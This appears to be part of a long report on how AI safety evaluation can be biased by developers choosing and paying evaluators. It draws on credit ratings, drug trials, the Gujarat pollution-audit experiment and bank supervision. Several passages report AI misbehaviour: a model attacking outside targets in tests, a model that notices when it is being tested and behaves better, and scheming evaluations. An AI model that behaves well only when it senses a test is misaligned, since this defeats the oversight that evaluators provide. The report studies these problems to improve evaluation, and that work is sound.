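Frontier models are among the hardest products to assess. OpenAI's hacking exercise and UK AISI's gave quite different impressions of GPT-6 Astra, and such differences would make it worthwhile for a company to shop for a favourable evaluation. But OpenAI published both results, and a company that was shopping would have left out the less flattering one.

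The main objection to these models is that they only work if readers are gullible. A sophisticated investor who knew that three agencies had examined a product would treat two missing ratings as bad news, so the issuer would gain nothing by shopping. But investors often didn't know which agencies had examined a product. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledging that the market could not tell which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it. A reader of a developer's safety report is in the same position unless the developer lists every evaluator it approached.

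A single agency is also not always better than two. Two honest agencies are still better than one that lies. The same economists had earlier found that competition made overselling less attractive in a model of banks advising customers on the banks' own products. The argument against competition therefore applies only when issuers can shop for ratings. In the ratings model, forcing issuers to buy ratings from both agencies removes the problem and makes the second agency useful again.

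Bolton and colleagues tested other reforms in the same way. Paying the agency before the examination, whatever the result, removes its reason to lie, but the issuer can still withhold a bad rating. Requiring every commissioned rating to be published also stops issuers from shopping for ratings, and the market then does as well as the agencies' knowledge allows. However, an agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, so someone would have to check its methods. Issuers could also still use informal conversations before a contract to find out which agency would rate them favourably.

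Issuers in the model can also redesign a badly rated product until its main part just meets the required standard. This wastes money and misleads the trusting investors, who then overpay. AI developers are only partly comparable, because one that adds safeguards after a bad report may well have made its AI model safer. A developer that trained an AI model to pass one known test would be more like the issuer.

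### Honest researchers, biased field

A developer that can't suppress a report can still choose an evaluator whose methods it expects to produce favourable results. Industrial selection occurs when a research funder chooses researchers in the same way. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) named this effect and illustrated it with a medical disaster.

Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the 1970s hoped that suppressing them with drugs would also prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed the idea but warned that the drugs could make things worse. The research team around Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients died, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks rather than years. Drug companies funded the quicker method. The researchers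 who used it published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, until even cardiologists without industry money had adopted it. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large randomised trial, reported in 1989, found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

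Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry money. Holman and Bruner argue that three conditions were enough to mislead the field: researchers used different methods, the profession rewarded productivity, and companies could choose whom to fund.

Their simulation has 20 researchers deciding which of two treatments is better. The better one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%, but each researcher measures success slightly differently, so some methods make the worse treatment look better. Researchers try the treatment they currently believe in, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from one of the others, most likely a productive one. The company funds researchers whose methods favour its treatment by more than a set margin, and the money lets them run more trials. Even modest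 funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could not choose researchers by their methods.

A simpler calculation shows how the shift builds up. Suppose 100 researchers measure how often a model behaves dangerously. Eighty use a strict, accurate method that detects danger in 40% of tests, and 20 use a lenient method that detects it in 10%. A funder that likes reassuring results then triples the lenient group's output. After each round, a quarter of the researchers leave, and newcomers adopt each method in proportion to the number of published tests that used it.

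| Funding round | Researchers using the lenient method | Tests that use it | Average rate of danger in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| 1 | 20% | 43% | 27% |
| 2 | 26% | 51% | 25% |
| 3 | 32% | 59% | 22% |
| 4 | 39% | 65% | 20% |
| 5 | 45% | 71% | 19% |
| 6 | 52% | 76% | 17% |

By the sixth round, most researchers use the lenient method and the published average has halved. Nobody has falsified a result or changed their mind, so investigators would find no misconduct and a survey would show sincere agreement among the researchers.

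The arithmetic is the same whatever the funder's motives. A donor convinced that catastrophe is close could favour methods that tend to find danger, and the published average would rise instead. This matters in AI safety, where most outside money comes from one donor with its own views. But a philanthropist, unlike a drug company, has no product to sell and may be willing to learn that it was wrong, whereas the company in the model applies the same margin in every round, whatever the evidence.

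A second funder doesn't automatically reduce bias. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that funded the most productive researchers, and the bias became worse because industry money had made its recipients productive. The agency did better when it ignored industry-funded trials in judging applicants. A new AI safety donor could make the same mistake by relying on publication counts or by simply following the largest grantmaker's recommendations.

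Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model can see exactly how far each researcher's method favours its product, which even the researchers don't know. In their own model, the company has to learn from results whom to fund. It could still pull the field away from the truth, and more easily when the researchers' methods were more varied. They also doubt that a public agency could reliably identify industry-funded work, given how poorly researchers disclose such funding. Giving grants at random seemed to counteract the bias effectively in their simulations, because a lottery doesn't reward researchers for the advantage they gained from industry funding.

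The models may also overstate the danger because their simulated researchers take each other's data at face value and never argue about methods, whereas real researchers do. Many industry-funded cardiologists, for example, took leading roles in the trial that exposed the dangers of the heart drugs. But the correction came years late and required an expensive study of the kind that companies had declined to fund.

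### How much disagreement a field needs

An older line of work treats variety among researchers as a strength, whereas industrial selection makes it look like a weakness. This work began with the philosopher Philip Kitcher's question of how a community should divide its effort between rival approaches. Researchers who want only to find the truth may all choose the approach that looks most promising and leave the others untried. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of university lecture slides, gives Kitcher's conclusion that scientists who pursue fame may do better as a group than those who seek only the truth.

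For example, suppose ten researchers can work on either of two approaches. The favoured approach has a 60% chance of success if all ten work on it and 55% if eight do, while the rival has a 20% chance if two do. If two researchers switch to the rival, the chance that at least one approach succeeds rises from 60% to 64% (1 − 0.45 × 0.8). The rival will probably fail, but if the researchers on a successful approach share the credit equally, switching raises each of the two researchers' expected share from 6% to 10%. Wanting credit therefore gives them a reason to make a switch that also helps the field.

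The argument assumes that researchers can switch approaches whenever the odds favour it, but a safety researcher usually needs a grant, a job or access to a model first. If no funder will pay for the rival approach, two researchers can't take it up, however much credit they could expect, and the field stays at 60%.

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated researchers learning from one another's results. He found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' experiments, although it takes longer to reach an answer. If an unlucky early result reaches everyone at once, they may all drop a good idea, and nobody then collects the data that could correct the mistake.

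Suppose a new method works 55% of the time and the standard one works 50% of the time. Three teams each try the new method ten times, and a team gives up on it if fewer than half of the trials it knows about succeed. If the teams pool their 30 results, bad luck makes them all give up 23% of the time. If each team goes by its own ten results, all three give up only 2% of the time, and any team that carries on will produce the evidence to correct the others. But if the new method is worse and works only 45% of the time, at least one team persists with it 87% of the time when the teams don't pool their results, compared with 36% when they do.

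A field needs disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that a community can sustain disagreement by limiting what researchers hear about each other's work or by starting them off with extreme beliefs. With both at once, the disagreement never ended and the community failed to settle on the better theory. The same could happen in AI safety, where critics and defenders of a dominant position may hold strong views and also read different literatures. Adding more groups like these would increase diversity without helping the field find out who is right.

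Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran this kind of model with different parameters and found that the benefit of reduced communication is not robust. It appears when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and a small difference between the options. In the example of the three teams, if the new method worked 80% of the time, pooling the results would mislead them less than once in a thousand cases, so keeping their results separate would gain them almost nothing.

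Some questions in AI safety look hard in this sense, such as whether an AI model would misbehave if all the evidence available to it indicated that nobody was watching. Even so, the formal models are a poor argument for secrecy, because teams can publish everything and still disagree about what to try next, provided that each has money that doesn't depend on the others' opinion. *In Epistemic Networks* is a reason to prefer separate funding to secrecy, because the case for separate funding doesn't rest on the fragile claim that ignorance of others' results helps.

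Philosophers and modellers disagree about how much diversity itself contributes. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving a group's answers, such as including stubborn members or making communication noisy, work by keeping its proposed solutions varied for longer. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether diversity is the decisive factor. Holman and Bruner's simulation adds to the doubt, because a wider spread of methods made the community less reliable even before the company spent anything. The simulated researchers in Zollman's model differ in what they believe and know, whereas those in Holman and Bruner's also differ in how they measure, and some of their instruments are bad. This suggests that a field gains much more from people who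 back different ideas than from people who can't agree on what counts as evidence.

### Many funders and the unilateralist's curse

If having separate funders protects unpopular ideas, it also protects bad ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents, each of whom could take an action that affects them all. Every agent wants what is best for everyone but can misjudge whether the action is a good idea. If each follows its own judgement, the action happens whenever the most optimistic agent approves of it, which is more often than it should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less.

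Research funding fits this description, since a project needs only one willing donor to go ahead. Suppose that five funders judge proposals independently, and that each has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a certain harmful project. The chance that at least one approves it is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The project is therefore more than four times as likely to go ahead as it would be with a single funder, even though each of the five is just as careful.

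Having more funders also helps good projects that most funders dislike, by the same arithmetic. Suppose each funder independently has a 70% chance of rejecting a valuable but unorthodox proposal. The proposal fails 70% of the time with one funder but only 17% of the time with five, because all five would have to reject it (0.7⁵).

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how common and how damaging the harmful projects are. Suppose that out of 100 proposals, 90 are good but unorthodox and 10 are harmful. On average, a single funder would support 27 good projects and half a harmful one, while five independent funders would together support about 75 good projects and 2.3 harmful ones. The extra funders are a mistake only if a harmful project does more than about 27 times as much damage as a good project does good. Most safety research is far less dangerous than that, since a bad study usually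 wastes money and misleads some readers for a while. But publishing a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous could do that much damage, and it can't be undone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position would not act. Agents could follow it by talking until they agree, by becoming more cautious once they realise that others have held back, or by deferring to a common authority. The essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the principle performs poorly when tested against history, and quotes the original paper's admission that the historical record does not clearly support it. This objection seems right for research, because findings that overturn a field often start with someone whom most colleagues would have turned down, and conformity would block those findings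 as well as harmful work.

Both effects depend on the funders making *separate* judgements. If the five always agree, they are really one funder with five bank accounts. For a case in between, suppose that half the time they all follow a shared opinion and otherwise they judge independently:

| How the five funders judge | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree, like a single funder | 5% | 70% |
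| Share one opinion half the time | 14% | 43% |
| Always independent | 23% | 17% |

Correlated judgement removes both the danger and the benefit of having many funders. Even without coordinating, funders who hire from the same circle and consult the same advisers will often make the same mistakes. A diligent donor who hears that the largest grantmaker has rejected a proposal may sensibly count that against it, but if every donor does so, the first rejection decides the matter. Under the principle of conformity, funders would align their judgements on purpose. That is reasonable for the few projects that could do irreversible harm, but applying it to all research would recreate a single funder.

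### Who may say yes, and who picks the verdict

A deficient firm that shops among auditors and an unorthodox researcher who applies to several donors both need only one yes. If each of n independent judges says yes with probability q, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which rises with n. Improving the researcher's chance usually benefits everyone, because a grant only starts the work and other people can check the results later. But improving the firm's chance harms everyone else, because readers treat a published pass as a reason to stop checking.

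Using several auditors can help if the disclosure rule changes so that each may publish its own report without the firm's consent. With three auditors, a deficient firm then escapes criticism only in the rare case that all three miss the problem. But sound firms are more likely to be criticised unfairly. If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of wrongly failing a sound firm, that firm will face at least one unfair report 49% of the time. Readers would therefore have to look at each auditor's reasons instead of treating a single failing report as final, and developers could fairly complain if regulators didn't.

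If three auditors share all their blind spots, a deficient firm gains nothing by shopping among them, and the public gains nothing from making it publish all three reports. Adding evaluators with different assumptions makes full publication much more informative, but it also gives a developer that controls publication a wider range of reports to choose from. A government that pays for a more varied group of evaluators but lets developers decide which reports appear could therefore end up with more misleading passes than before.

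## Experiments and natural experiments in other audited fields

No experiment seems to have measured how much being paid by a client biases an AI evaluator, but researchers have studied pollution auditors, bank supervisors, rating agencies and drug trials. In the best of these studies, a lottery or a legal timetable determined who examined whom. It is hard to learn much when firms choose their own auditors, because firms that choose strict auditors probably differ from firms that choose lenient ones, and a difference in their reports could come from the firms or from the auditors.

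### Assigning and paying auditors in Gujarat

The most direct test comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where a court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit from 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

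Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. Over two years they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported.
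3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of the other plants without telling the auditors, so they could compare both groups of reports with independent measurements.

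| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checkers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of any pollutant falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

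Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but back-checkers found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report compliance at plants assigned by lottery than at plants that had hired it. The comparison of each firm's readings with the back-checks is less precise, because the researchers had far fewer readings of both kinds.

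Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. A few extreme readings account for much of the average drop, which shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

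The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains the pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it. Truthful reports changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear the consequences. A truthful report on an AI developer may likewise change little if no regulator, customer or insurer is prepared to act on it.

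The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. The best evidence on a single change is that reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when pay for accuracy began. That timing is suggestive, but the researchers did not choose at random who would receive the bonus. Tentative evidence also supports back-checks, since audit firms that had recently faced one at an ordinary plant reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. The data do not isolate the effect of random assignment or of the central pool.

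Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if the auditors were paid from a pool. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee, or return part of it to the client, and still invent the readings. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a fairly high chance of an audit. The 80% figure therefore doesn't apply to a proposal to pay AI evaluators from a common fund while developers go on choosing them. Gujarat's three-year limit on working for the same plant also did little by itself, since it was already in force when auditors were falsifying nearly a third of readings.

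Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt. The researchers acknowledge that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors. About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but this depends on rough assumptions about the harm from pollution.

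### Bias that examiners do not notice

Paying for accuracy should do less to correct examiners who sincerely believe their biased judgements than auditors who knowingly invent readings. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found signs of such sincere bias by comparing the public and private judgements of people affiliated with an interested party. The private judgements leaned the same way as the public ones, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. This suggests that they believed what they said, since people who were only trying to please a client should have moved back towards a neutral view in private.

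Two differences may explain why better incentives removed most of the false reporting in Gujarat, while Moore and colleagues found that incentives alone were not enough. A pollution reading leaves much less room for interpretation than a judgement about an uncertain quantity, where an examiner can lean towards the client at each step without noticing. The Gujarat reform also stopped plants from choosing and paying their auditors, whereas Moore and colleagues kept the affiliation with the client.

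AI evaluation includes both kinds of work. Counting how often a model attacks a forbidden target is similar to the pollution auditor's work. Deciding whether a developer's safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable is closer to what the people in the laboratory did, so an evaluator who does this has more reason to worry about working alongside the developer's staff. It is hard to say how much more, because a laboratory can't reproduce years of contact with a client, which might strengthen the bias, or training and review by colleagues, which might weaken it.

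Medicine has much more evidence about the finished research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane review, which pools the research on a medical question by a set method. It covered 75 papers, each of which had compared a group of drug or device studies. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported more favourable results and conclusions than studies with other sponsors.

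Sponsored studies also reached conclusions that matched their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of independently funded studies. If results and conclusions agreed in 90 of every 100 independently funded studies, for example, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. The 0.83 ratio comes from only six papers, and its margin of error runs from 0.70 to 0.98, so the true gap could be large or almost nothing.

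The flaws on the usual checklists for weak studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they were getting, did not account for the difference. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) gives the reviewers' list of other ways a sponsor can influence a study: the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and the "spin" put on the conclusions. Much the same list would apply to an AI safety report, as the two hacking exercises for GPT-6 Astra suggest.

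Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive". The pattern is well established, but its cause is less certain. Companies may pay mostly for trials of products that they already have good reason to expect to work, in which case some of the favourable results would be correct. This doesn't so easily explain why sponsored studies' conclusions go beyond their own data, because that finding comes from comparing each study's conclusions with its own results. The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers measured how sponsorship changed the apparent benefit of a treatment, but that their methods and results varied too much to combine.

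### When a third rating agency grew

Credit ratings offer a test of whether adding more examiners reduces any bias that sponsors introduce. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the industry until a third agency, Fitch, won a substantial share of the market. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared the two older agencies' ratings as competition from Fitch increased.

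The ratings got worse in three ways. They rose on average, followed bond yields less closely, and became poorer at predicting which borrowers would default. Yields are the returns investors demand, so they reflect the market's view of the risk. The poorer predictions suggest that the ratings didn't rise just because companies had become safer, since the ratings should then still have separated good borrowers from bad ones as well as before.

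The theory of ratings shopping predicts this result, but Becker and Milbourn offer several explanations and their data can't distinguish between them. Fitch's growth was also not randomly assigned across industries. If Fitch won customers in industries where credit risk was changing for other reasons, competition might have had little to do with the agencies' worse performance there. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share with controls for this kind of problem. They also set out the opposing view, that agencies value their reputations too much to inflate ratings for the sake of business.

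Ratings of government debt suggest that the effect of competition depends on which competitor gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* follows four agencies from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so S&P and Moody's were not simply copying it. Pressure from regulators also weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

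The evidence from Fitch is a good reason to doubt that more evaluators always help, but a much weaker reason to keep their number small. Issuers paid Fitch as they paid its rivals, so its growth added another agency with the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. An AI evaluator that developers neither choose nor pay would not have the conflict of interest that another firm competing for their contracts would have.

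### Bank supervisors and embedded evaluators

Anthropic has borrowed its model of independent scrutiny from banking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators and cited as a precedent the regulatory supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On October 15, 2026, the company announced that six METR employees had begun work there. It argued that regulators station examiners inside large banks because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admitted the parallel was imperfect.

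American banking also offers an unusually clean test of whether examiners apply the same rules in the same way. Banks with a state charter have two supervisors, one state and one federal, who take turns. Each bank is examined every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and condition, and the schedule determines which supervisor examines it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered 1996 to 2010 and included banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better on a scale from 1 (soundest) to 5. One of the researchers, Amit Seru, said that including weaker banks did not change the results.

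Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, according to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, and the states then reversed some of the downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervision. The federal supervisors' strictness seems to have been at least partly justified, because the more lenient a state was towards a bank, compared with the federal agency, the more likely that bank was to get into severe trouble later.

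In the 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues thought that industry influence over regulators could explain some of the differences between states. In the next year's version, they instead attributed the gap to state regulators' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that supervisors are lenient with banks where they hope to work. The gap is therefore better established than its causes. Still, the later finding is some evidence against the worry that evaluators soften their reports because they want jobs at developers, although AI developers probably compete much harder for evaluators' staff than small banks do for examiners.

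This evidence counts against the basic idea behind Anthropic's comparison, that a person with inside access and official powers will be strict. State supervisors had both, and were more lenient than federal colleagues applying identical rules. If their employers' priorities and resources explain the gap, similar factors could affect an evaluator who depends on good relations with a developer or has too few colleagues. The evidence doesn't test permanent presence, because the banks in the sample were fairly small and received periodic visits, while resident examiners work at the largest banks.

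METR also lacks the legal mandate that even the lenient supervisors had. Banks have some choice of supervisor, because they can choose a state or national charter, but they must have one. Anthropic invited METR in, and according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts have objected that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation. A legal duty to accept evaluators would bring the arrangement closer to bank supervision, especially if someone other than the developer chose them.

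The other missing element is a second opinion. The states' leniency could be measured only because federal supervisors examined the same banks under the same rules. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR was the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. Outsiders would therefore have no equally informed judgement to help them tell whether METR was too lenient or too harsh.

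Rotation would supply that comparison, but it wouldn't make either examiner stricter. Suppose a strict examiner finds a problem 80% of the time and a lenient one finds it 40% of the time. Over two visits, the chance of missing the problem is 4% if both examiners are strict (0.2 × 0.2), 12% if one is strict and one lenient (0.2 × 0.6), and 36% if both are lenient (0.6 × 0.6). Alternating strict and lenient examiners would therefore be a large improvement for a developer that previously had only lenient ones, but would triple the chance of a miss at a developer that previously had only strict ones. New examiners would also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor has to learn a complicated client's affairs, and a frontier developer is surely such a client.

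Staffing is another weak point in the analogy. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined practice, while six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He may be too pessimistic, since six specialists with a narrow question can find out a lot. But if a shortage of resources helped make state supervisors lenient, an understaffed evaluator could also miss problems, even if it remained fully independent.

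### Newcomers after a leading scientist dies

A field's leaders can influence which claims researchers try to establish, before auditors check whether those claims are true. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to areas of the life sciences when an eminent researcher died prematurely. Such a death is a natural experiment because its timing is usually unrelated to whether the field was about to change direction anyway.

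The working-paper version of Azoulay and colleagues' study covers 452 academic life scientists. After one of them died, collaborators published far fewer articles in that scientist's research area. Other scientists published 8.6% more there on average, and many of them had not worked in the area before. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their articles became highly cited.

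The outsiders had apparently been staying away by choice, which is relevant to AI safety. They seemed reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive, so the loss would not have shown up in records of rejected grants or papers. Even after the leader's death, they entered only areas where they could expect a less hostile reception. Azoulay and colleagues identify intellectual, social and financial barriers in the other areas.

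This may not be suppression. An outsider may sensibly avoid a question that a brilliant specialist is likely to answer first, and citations measure attention better than they measure truth. An increase of 8.6% is also modest. When a leading biologist dies, the field's funders can still support newcomers, but when a large donor leaves, the field loses the donor's money, as happened in AI safety when FTX collapsed. The study is therefore a better argument for periodically changing the people who judge proposals than for removing a dominant funder.

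### What would have to hold for AI

The Gujarat results depended on having something to check the auditors against, and parts of AI evaluation meet this condition. For example, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs of UK AISI's exercise. If another evaluator had falsely reported no attacks, a back-checker who repeated the exercise 100 times would have only about a three-in-a-million chance of seeing none (0.88¹⁰⁰). But clearer instructions almost eliminated the attacks, so the back-checker would have to use exactly the same wording as the evaluator. This would expose an invented result, but not a choice of instructions that made Astra look safer. Gujarat's auditors had less room for such choices because the pollutant, the sampling location and the legal limit were all fixed in advance.

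Evaluators have no agreed measurement to repeat for the most serious questions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by UK AISI on tests of whether models secretly pursue aims of their own. UK AISI judged that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and encouraged exaggerated interpretations. Two evaluators could disagree about such a test without either reporting anything false, so a bonus for matching the back-check would mostly reward them for thinking alike.

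Repeating a test is also of little use if the model recognises it both times. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the Anthropic model showed signs of noticing a test about 13% of the time and then generally behaved unusually well. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of test-like situations, it misbehaved more often in some cases. Plants in Gujarat similarly knew the date of an audit and could run their pollution controls for the day, but the back-checkers came unannounced. For AI, the nearest equivalent to an unannounced visit may be to examine records of ordinary use, which a model is less likely to treat as a test. Embedded evaluators are well placed to examine a company's internal use of its models, but Reuters reports that METR cannot access customer data at Anthropic.

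A shortage of examiners would also limit random assignment in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it needed. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model for any one danger, and it would make no sense to choose at random between a biosecurity group and a specialist in AI agents. Random assignment could still help with only two suitable candidates, because neither would gain future work by pleasing the developer. But the threat of exclusion would be much weaker, because a regulator would hesitate to strike off one of only two examiners for false reports. Duflo and colleagues mention that reputation may matter more in a small market, but add that American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

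Access is the hardest condition to meet. A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and once inside, an auditor could take a sample from the chimney. An AI evaluator examines what the developer provides, for as long as the developer allows. Assigning evaluators by lottery and paying them from a central fund would not have given SecureBio a fifth day with Astra. Back-checking requires even more access, because a second team needs the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and settings, before the developer changes it. If a law assigned evaluators but left them to negotiate access, a developer could delay the first team and refuse the second.

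## Publication records and interviews: industry's weight in AI research

Five AI companies wrote 37% of the safety and reliability papers that eleven leading institutions published between January 2020 and March 2025, but received most of the citations. Researchers and policymakers tend to start from widely cited work, so the companies may influence what counts as a safety problem even where they don't choose evaluators or fund grants. Publication records measure the companies' share of research but are much weaker evidence that this share has pushed out other views, so it helps to interview researchers as well.

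### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers on generative AI, and added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. Of the 9,439 papers they found, they classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, using keywords and then an OpenAI model, which also sorted these papers into eight topics. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of each paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

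For generative AI research as a whole, the totals were:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| – Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| – Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| – OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| – Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| – Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. However, average citation counts depend heavily on a few papers. The dataset seems to lack the roughly 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper on alignment (making models behave as people intend). Including them would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480.

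The companies' lead in citations was even larger in safety research, mostly because of work on alignment and on testing and evaluation. University researchers had much more weight in work on ethics and bias, such as whether a model makes more errors about some groups of people than others. The companies' lead mostly disappears when papers are counted instead of citations, although Google DeepMind still published more safety papers than any of the universities. Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety (16%, compared with 12% at the universities), so they don't seem to be neglecting the subject.

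Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect what happens after a product reaches the public. In a keyword search, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright or similar areas of risk. Companies had almost as many papers as universities on factual and coding errors (24 compared with 28), but far fewer on misinformation (8 compared with 53). Commercial interest could explain this pattern, because errors drive customers away while misinformation mostly harms other people. But the counts are small, a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and universities also paid little attention to these risks.

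Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely but catastrophic risks first, which they think spread from the companies to some university centres. Publication counts can't be used to separate these two causes, which need different remedies. A grant from a safety donor could free a researcher from a company's commercial interests, but the grant would do nothing for research on misinformation if the donor also puts catastrophic risks first. The study received money from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, none of which is among the thirteen safety funders in Manifund's tally. It may be a small example of what funders with a different outlook can add, though they too may have picked researchers who already agreed with them.

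The data end in March 2025, when the companies had published very little on the safety of AI agents. Agents have since become one of the main things evaluators test.

### Papers that acknowledge company money

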